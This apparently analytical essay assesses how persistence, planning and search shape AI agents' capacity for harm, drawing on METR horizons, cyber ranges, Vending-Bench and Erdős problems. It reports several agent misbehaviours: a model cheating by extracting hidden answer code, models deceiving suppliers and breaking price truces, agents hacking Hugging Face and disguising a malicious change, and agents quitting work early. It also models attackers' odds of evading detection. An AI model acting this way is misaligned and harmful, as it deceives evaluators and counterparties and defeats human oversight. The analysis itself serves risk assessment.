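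METR (2026) has no estimate it considers robust for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

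None of the three is quite right for judging how much harm a model could do. A model that finds a hidden answer has shown some skill at getting around a computer's restrictions, which is useful to an attacker, but it hasn't shown that it can do the assigned task. By October 2026 METR had added no model to its series after Mythos Preview, so the strongest models of that autumn had no published time horizon.

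### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. He proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing during every minute that a human would need. Its chance of success then halves over each further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive material decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

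Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, or 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To convert a 50% horizon to an 80% one, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives

t = h · ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322h

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes on the older suite, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The same calculation gives a predicted 99% horizon of 51 seconds.

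The half-life model fits newer AI systems less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 hours for Mythos Preview, but the horizons in METR's data are 70 minutes and 3.1 hours. Under the half-life model, an 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon, and every system in the table falls below that. If METR's curve is too shallow, that may account for part of the gap, because it would lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one.

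In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's first model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the ratio for most recent models than Ord's original 32%.

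If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, persistence helps more than the half-life model implies, because an agent that gets through the first hours is more likely to get through the next. But Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves differ by a factor of twenty on the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, and the data don't show which is right.

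A task's length might also have nothing to do with accumulated risk. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats it as a rating of difficulty, like the rating of an opponent in chess. METR's curve already has this form, because its formula is the same as

p = h^β / (h^β + t^β)

If agents fail at long tasks because there are more chances to make a mistake, they can improve their odds by checking and retrying each part. But if they fail because long tasks tend to include something hard, dividing up the work will help only if it makes the hard part easier.

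### What repeated runs reveal

The risk may only appear to fall because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are treacherous, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are safe, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The risk within each group stays constant, but across both groups an agent succeeds at 75% of 10-minute tasks, 52% of 40-minute tasks and 47% of 80-minute tasks. Success falls steeply at first and then only slightly, because the agent is already failing almost all of the longer treacherous tasks.

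Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November 2026 preprint, that it applies to METR's curves. Any such curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each carry a constant risk, or from tasks whose risk rises along the way, so no amount of such data can show that the risk falls within a task.

Running the same task twice can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task, since the agent faces the same total risk. The single task with the same success rate as the two runs is longer than two hours if the risk falls during a task, and shorter if it rises.

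Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose risk clearly fell. The risk appeared to rise for the five strongest models in the older release. In the newer release, three of the five strong models suitable for the most careful comparison showed a rise, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

These results rest on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. An apparent rise in the failure rate could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao, the only author, reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, although Zhao checked the proofs. The safer conclusion is that nobody has yet shown that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

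A model's repeated runs at a task tend to end the same way, which suggests that an agent gains less from trying again than it would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if each outcome had depended only on the task's length and chance. Zhao cites another analysis with the same implication, in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. If runs were independent, each would need an 84% chance of success for all four to succeed half the time, and even the 80% horizon is usually at least four times shorter than the 50% horizon.

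Persistence adds less than it would if each try were independent, because an agent that succeeds half the time is often one that reliably does half of the tasks. On tasks of about two hours, where GPT-5 succeeds about 50% of the time, four independent tries would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But GPT-5 failed about a third of those tasks on every run, so more tries of the same kind would probably raise its success rate only to about 67%. This consistency between runs also makes an agent more dependable on the tasks it can do, which is what an attacker with only one chance needs.

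### When an agent's own mistakes make it worse

A small improvement in accuracy at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If a model needs to get every step right, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the model could complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from this argument.

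One experiment tested execution separately from planning by giving models both the plan and the facts needed to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the runs grew longer, partly because models became more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it.

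When an agent's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, its user might do better to restart it with a clean record than to let it continue. But a restart also discards what the agent has learned about the task, which on a long debugging job may be most of the value of the work so far. Deleting the mistakes and keeping the lessons would be better than either, but the agent would have to be able to tell them apart.

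*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of failure longer work produces. It divides a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Arrows that all land to the left of a target show bias, while arrows scattered all around it show variance. The paper calls errors more incoherent when variance makes up a larger share of the total. For example, if the average of a model's answers is 3 units from the truth and the answers have a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, of which variance contributes 16, or 64%.

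Failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, for every task and leading model the researchers measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will fix the incoherence.

This is consistent with the finding that runs usually agree on success or failure, because an agent can fail a task ten times out of ten and fail differently each time. Varied failures are bad for anyone relying on a single long run. They are less of a problem for someone who can make many runs and easily check the results, because runs that go wrong in different ways explore more possibilities than runs that repeat the same mistake.

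### What more inference compute buys

In an early test of repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) gave a now obsolete model up to 250 tries at each of a set of real programming problems. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one try and 56% with 250. If it had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, 250 independent tries would have solved practically all of them, so here too some problems were easy for the model and others were nearly or entirely out of reach. The programming problems came with tests that could confirm a solution. On problems without such tests, the usual ways of choosing among answers stopped improving after a few hundred tries.

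Those attempts were separate and fairly short. The UK's AI Security Institute tested longer continuous efforts on its cyber range, where the 32-step attack mentioned earlier runs from surveying a simulated company network to taking it over. The Institute varied both the model and its token budget, so its results help separate longer effort from better models:

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, of 32 |
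|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens. Replacing it with Mythos Preview, released about two months later, added another six at the same budget. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, better models added about eight steps with no increase in tokens. A tenfold increase in tokens therefore helped roughly as much as one good new model, but a user can buy more tokens immediately and without any particular skill, whereas a better model has to come from a developer.

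The Institute found no plateau up to 100 million tokens, but progress grew with the logarithm of the token budget, so each equal gain required more tokens than the last. If every tenfold increase kept adding six steps, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times its larger budget to average all 32 steps. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the steps differ in difficulty and one of them could be beyond the model. OpenAI's later long-running models are more persistent still, but they also differ from earlier models in other ways, so their results don't isolate the effect of persistence.

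Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and GPT-5.5 matched its initial three completions in ten runs. Mythos Preview's improvement to six in the later evaluation could easily be due to chance. The full completions still matter because they show that an agent can carry out a long series of known kinds of steps without human intervention.

The range has no active defenders, and an agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. In the earlier formula, this means the chance that a failed try ends the attempt is zero, the value most favourable to persistence. Suppose that a successful run includes 32 noticeable mistakes, one per step, and that defenders have a 5% chance of catching the agent each time. The agent would escape detection in 19% of these runs, and a 60% completion rate would fall to about 12%. If the chance of being caught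 were 1% per mistake, the rate would fall to about 43%. Nobody has published a measurement of the real figure, and it probably varies widely between organisations.

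## How well do AI systems plan?

A larger token budget lets an agent make more attempts, but the agent still has to choose which ones to make. Researchers can test several parts of planning separately: ordering known actions, managing a budget over time, revising a plan after a surprise, splitting up a large job, and predicting what an opponent will do. By 2026 the best AI systems matched specialised software at ordering known actions. They did worse when a plan depended on judging what mattered or predicting how someone would react.

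### Ordering known actions

For years, some researchers argued that language models cannot plan. The best known were Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues, who titled a 2022 paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. In 2023 they published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems whose solutions a program can check. In one type, the model reads a description of stacked blocks and must list the moves that produce a different arrangement.

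Critics argued that a language model matches patterns in text and cannot work through the consequences of each step. Tests on scrambled problems, in which random strings replace the names of actions and objects, seemed to confirm this. Early models failed almost completely, even though scrambling leaves the logic unchanged and makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder problems. PlanBench's block problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 moves, while theirs have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 moves. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight problem types, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with a separate program. For comparison, they ran classical planners, which search systematically through possible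 sequences of actions, for up to 30 minutes per task.

| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (the best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The critics were right about the models of their time, but their general claim no longer holds. Memory of familiar puzzles explains only part of the improvement since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types even with the names scrambled. On the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were scrambled.

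Gemini's lead over the best classical planner depends on two types of problem with repetitive solutions. On the other six types, the planner solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. One of those six types was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 tasks, and the planner solved 22.

This contest matters less to an agent's capacity for harmful action than it might seem, because an agent with tools can run a classical planner itself. A planner needs only one processor core and often finishes in seconds. But somebody first has to write down every available action and exactly what it does. The test supplies a complete and correct list, and nothing unexpected happens during the plan, conditions that few real projects meet.

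### Managing a budget for a year

Vending-Bench tests planning in a simulated business where the agent must find out most facts for itself. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders products by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep doing all of them.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran each model five times, with up to 2,000 messages per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, finishing with $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

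In its shortest run, Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then couldn't stock the machine. It also misread the bankruptcy rule and announced it was closing the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Other runs failed because the model forgot orders or fell into loops from which it rarely recovered.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so they doubt that memory limits were the cause. The models could keep notes outside that memory, but Sonnet never reread the long summaries it wrote every day. Inconsistency was a more obvious problem. All the models used their tools less over time, and most eventually stopped selling anything.

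Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, supplier bankruptcies and customers demanding refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance at $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $9,619. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices.

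The best models have largely overcome the inconsistency that ruined runs in early 2025, and judgement now accounts for more of the difference between models. For example, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which the model paid a supplier before agreeing what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

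AI systems may have plenty of room to improve their judgement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance, though no person is known to have earned that much.

The scores also depend on how willing a model is to act unethically. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors but behaved better. Earlier Claude models had deceived others to make money, while Andon Labs found no case of Opus 4.8 doing so. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that it was worse at planning.

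### Revising a plan after a surprise

An agent that has misunderstood its situation needs to notice the mistake and change its plan. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting agents in games they have never played and scoring how efficiently they learn the rules. The newsletter item *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra, released a few weeks after Opus 5, scored 62.7% in the test's default setup and 99.9% in a setup that OpenAI designed.

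According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. It also cost $19,000 to run, compared with $26,000 for the default setup. The comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributed, but it suggests that the model performed well below its ability in the default setup because its earlier reasoning was discarded. Anyone who tests an agent in only one setup could similarly underestimate what it can do.

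### Splitting up a large project

Nobody appears to have published a test of delegation alone, so the best evidence comes from large software projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes giving agents two projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and built software to coordinate the agents. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was low quality.

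These projects were easy to check. An agent could write tests and keep changing the program to pass more of them. Greenblatt saw agents set poor priorities and declare the work finished too early, but these mistakes did little lasting damage because the agents could keep iterating.

The agents did much worse when Greenblatt asked them to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to slightly more than a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas, choosing which to investigate, and deciding how long to spend on each.

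From this and other evidence, Greenblatt guesses that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. He doesn't identify the two large projects in his test, so nobody else can repeat it.

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that developers can train AI more easily on tasks with quick, reliable checks. Greenblatt adds that an agent can also use the check while it works. He compares three kinds of task: those that agents can check themselves, those that only their developers can check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to drop more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third, so he thinks the agent's own use of checks helps more than the easier training.

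Another explanation is that these projects are easy to divide. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a giant team of people who each knew little about the whole could do them too. On this view the agents are completing many short jobs, and their real horizon may be a few days or a week. If ease of checking matters more, an agent could carry out a long, tightly connected harmful operation as long as it could test each stage, but if ease of division matters more, it would struggle with any operation where each decision depends on all the others.

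The distinction between tasks that are easy and hard to check is also rough. A comment on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* separates work that is hard to check only because checking takes a lot of resources from work that is hard to check for other reasons, and predicts that AI will automate the first kind much sooner. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that a task may look uncheckable partly because current models are bad at it.

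Even with good tests, AI systems can complete most of a task more easily than all of it. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), which lists results on 30 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs got 81% of the way to a complete solution on average, but the model fully solved only 40% of the tasks. An attack that gets 81% of the way may achieve nothing, or it may already have exposed private data, depending on which part is missing.

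Delegation also requires checking the delegate's work. In the first Vending-Bench, a second agent collected cash and restocked the machine on the main agent's instructions. Sonnet, the top scorer, often asked the second agent what it had achieved, while the other models generally gave it instructions without following up.

### Foreseeing an opponent

Vending-Bench Arena puts several AI agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can trade and make agreements, but each is scored separately. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals were all buying drinks for $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Reece (2026) quotes this account from the news site TechCrunch. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin on each drink in return for the customers who would choose the cheapest machine.

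But breaking an agreement doesn't require much foresight. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces and Sol only two, yet Sol won. Opus 5 also paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Where progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes them as significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary. Those agents predate Sol and Astra. A vending machine game is poor evidence that the newer models have overcome these weaknesses,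 partly because rivals who accept a price agreement at face value are easier to predict than a security team looking for intruders.

### A thousand transcripts and six days

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed what happens when people give AI agents a huge job that is hard to check. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

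One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all the transcripts, even if each were only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed several layers of further agents. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computation and received well over a thousand pages of analysis.

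METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of its AI analysts as fast but often unreliable. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts' reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

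The analysts also tended to take the point of view of the agents they were studying. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

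Some of the attacking agents were also Sol, so the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately, but they found no specific case of it. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although better instructions helped somewhat. This agrees with Greenblatt's experience of software projects, but he also took part in the investigation, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

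A tool like this would help an attacker search a large number of stolen files when any valuable item would do, because the attacker could check each find. It would help less with deciding which of a thousand findings should change the plan.

### How planning changes what persistence is worth

Planning helps a persistent agent choose which attempts to make, remember what has failed, and avoid attempts that would give it away. To compare these, suppose that exactly one of 1,000 approaches works and that the agent can make up to 1,000 tries. If it never repeats a failure and has no idea which approach is best, the one that works is equally likely to come at any point in its list. It reaches the i-th approach only if it survives i − 1 failures. With N approaches on the list and a chance d that each failure ends the attempt, its overall chance of success is the average over all positions:

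(1 − (1 − d)^N) / (N·d)

| How the agent chooses its tries | Success if failures are harmless | Success if d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no record of failures | 63% | 9% |
| Never repeating a failure | 100% | 10% |
| Never repeating, from a shortlist of 50 that includes the right approach | 100% | 79% |

Keeping a record helps an agent a lot when failures are harmless but barely helps when they are dangerous. The agent then needs either a good shortlist of options or attempts that are less likely to be noticed.

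A shortlist can also leave out the only approach that works. When failures are harmless, an agent with time for all 1,000 tries can only lower its chance of success by skipping some. But when each failure carries a 1% risk, a shortlist with only a one in seven chance of including the right approach is still slightly better than trying everything. An agent attacking a well-defended target can therefore benefit from a shortlist even if it is poor at judging what to try.

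Keeping a record depends mostly on software, and current agents can do it if their setup allows. Choosing a good shortlist and staying quiet require the kinds of judgement METR found agents weakest at, but the agent doesn't have to choose the shortlist itself. Greenblatt expects large gains from a person giving an agent 15 minutes of advice every day or so, because agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. A criminal with some experience of break-ins could give that kind of advice.

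## How far does search replace inventive judgement?

An experienced criminal can tell an AI agent which known approaches are worth trying, but the agent would have to find an undiscovered approach itself. If it is patient but has poor judgement, it can only generate many ideas and keep whichever works. Long before such agents existed, people were arguing about whether this could ever be enough.

### Can speed turn into insight?

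The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge raised this doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight. The natural answer is no, because even centuries of extra thinking time would give the dog only the thoughts that a dog can have.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that no other animal can.

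According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom held that the forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is especially good at. A collective superintelligence, for example, does best on work that its members can divide up and do in parallel. But each form could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster could do a thousand years of research in a year, some of it on designing a better mind.

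Vinge and Bostrom don't really contradict each other, because Bostrom starts with minds that can already do science. Faster thinking leads to better thinking only if a mind can propose improvements and recognise which of them work. People can sometimes do both, but a dog can't do either, so speeding up its mind wouldn't make it think any better.

One objection to distinguishing the quality of thinking from its speed is that quality reduces to speed, since a person with enough paper and time could work through any computer program by hand, including a program for a mind far cleverer than their own. But the person would first need to have the program, and finding it requires invention.

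Direct reach usually matters more than indirect reach in determining how much harm a system can do. A criminal who needs a new idea this month gains little from a system that would first have to spend years designing a cleverer successor.

### Invention as generation and selection

The opposing view is that invention consists of generating candidates and keeping the ones that work. Evolution is the usual example, since mutations are undirected but selection among them has produced eyes and wings. If this view is right, making enough attempts and checking them well amounts to inventive judgement, and a system needs no separate talent for having ideas.

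Some AI systems already work like this. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and an evolutionary search builds on the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) survey automated research and note AlphaEvolve's reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

The number of attempts a system needs depends on how much information it gets from checking each one. Suppose an idea consists of 100 choices between two options, and only one combination works. Blind guessing could take 2^100 tries, or about 40 trillion years at a billion tries per second. If the check could confirm each choice separately, 200 tries would always be enough. Evolution benefits from partial checks of this kind, because an eye that barely works is more useful to an animal than no eye.

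Without partial checks, the number of tries a system needs depends heavily on the quality of its guesses. A system that gets each of 100 choices right 90% of the time will find the whole combination about once in 38,000 tries (0.9^100). At 95%, it will succeed about once in 170 tries, so improving its judgement by five percentage points cuts the number of tries needed by a factor of more than 200.

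So generating candidates and selecting the best can in principle replace judgement, but how much search this takes depends heavily on how good the generator already is. Language models start with a large advantage over mutations and dogs because they have learned from much of what people have written.

### The unit distance conjecture

The best-known invention by an AI system so far concerns the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with

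n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for every arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

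Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new construction uses a series of more complicated number systems, whose members behave like points in a space with more and more dimensions. Some of these numbers have a special property: adding one of them to any point moves it by exactly one unit once the whole arrangement is flattened onto a plane. Suppose that a system of dimension f gives a set of n = c^f points, and that each point is one unit away from b^f others on average. The number of pairs is then

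½ · c^f · b^f = ½ · n^(1 + ln b/ln c)

If b stays above 1 while f grows, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, and the conjecture is false.

Most of the ideas in the disproof already existed. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace the crucial ones to earlier number theorists, who had used similar series of number systems to design codes and pack spheres. Using number systems to look for a counterexample was not entirely new either, but letting the dimension grow without limit was. Most experts probably believed the conjecture, which may have discouraged them from looking this hard for a counterexample.

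The result is consistent with the view that invention is a search through combinations of known ideas. But it is poor evidence that search can replace judgement, because the model seems to have had some judgement too. In its reasoning, it suggested that the enormous complexity of certain constructions might yield counterexamples, and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." It made this choice before any check could have confirmed it.

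We also don't know how much searching the model did. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and that nobody had set it up to search through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues write that it produced the mathematics "in one shot", after which people improved the presentation with another AI system's help. However, OpenAI designed the model to work alone for very long periods, so a single run may include many abandoned ideas.

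Checking the proof took a lot of work in this case. A group of mathematicians verified it by hand, and others later translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the original was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

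Disproofs also suit AI search because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. The pseudonymous manuscript *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Count Ex Machina, 2026) makes this point and lists ten conjectures that AI reportedly disproved in 2026. One of these disproofs is allegedly invalid because the AI system used a mathematical object that the conjecture excludes. Such an argument could be correct at every step and still not refute the conjecture.

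### Sixty-eight open problems

A single famous success doesn't show how often AI systems fail. Developers usually announce the problems their models solved, without saying how many they tried or what it cost. Adamczewski and Bloom addressed this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing the problems in advance. From 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. It had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, and a program checked that the submission addressed exactly the original statement.

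GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets:

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
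| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

The extra attempts added only two solved problems, although they raised the total cost from about $20,000 for the first run to over $220,000. The official count rose from two to five, but one of the three additions was problem 1, which Astra had already solved in the first run. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it then because it cost more than $300. Some of the money paid for solving the same problems again.

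On a first look, the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and so did the four proofs of problem 126. Repeated runs can evidently produce varied ideas on problems the model can solve.

Astra failed all 172 attempts at the other 56 problems, which puts its average chance of success per attempt below about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. But the researchers ran it only two to five times on each problem. If Astra could solve a problem on one attempt in three, it would still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time, so it may have been capable of solving a few of the 56.

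By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs released by OpenAI. So at least a dozen problems that Astra failed to solve in the first run were solved within two months, though the total doesn't show how much came from better models and how much from more computation.

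Astra had a perfect check on all 68 problems and still failed on most of them, so a perfect check was clearly not enough. The Lean requirement probably lowered its score, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. Erdős problems are also an unusual sample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* observes that they account for AI's greatest successes in mathematics, and mathematicians are still trying to understand what makes them different.

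In all these cases, somebody else had also chosen the question. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which is the harder part in much of mathematics.

### Research without a quick check

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions that had no automatic check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus separate credit for running experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work.

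The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early approaches, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining days documenting why such methods don't work.

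Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. However, it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims. An agent can learn from a rejection that it should change something, but it still needs judgement to see which change matters. It is also unclear how good the reviewer was, since it never saw a paper that deserved to be accepted.

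This looks like a case where effort couldn't replace judgement, but the agents did not make as much effort as they could have. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for the model unspent, and one agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after yet another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped. Their best evidence is a second attempt at one of the questions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way. (It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.)

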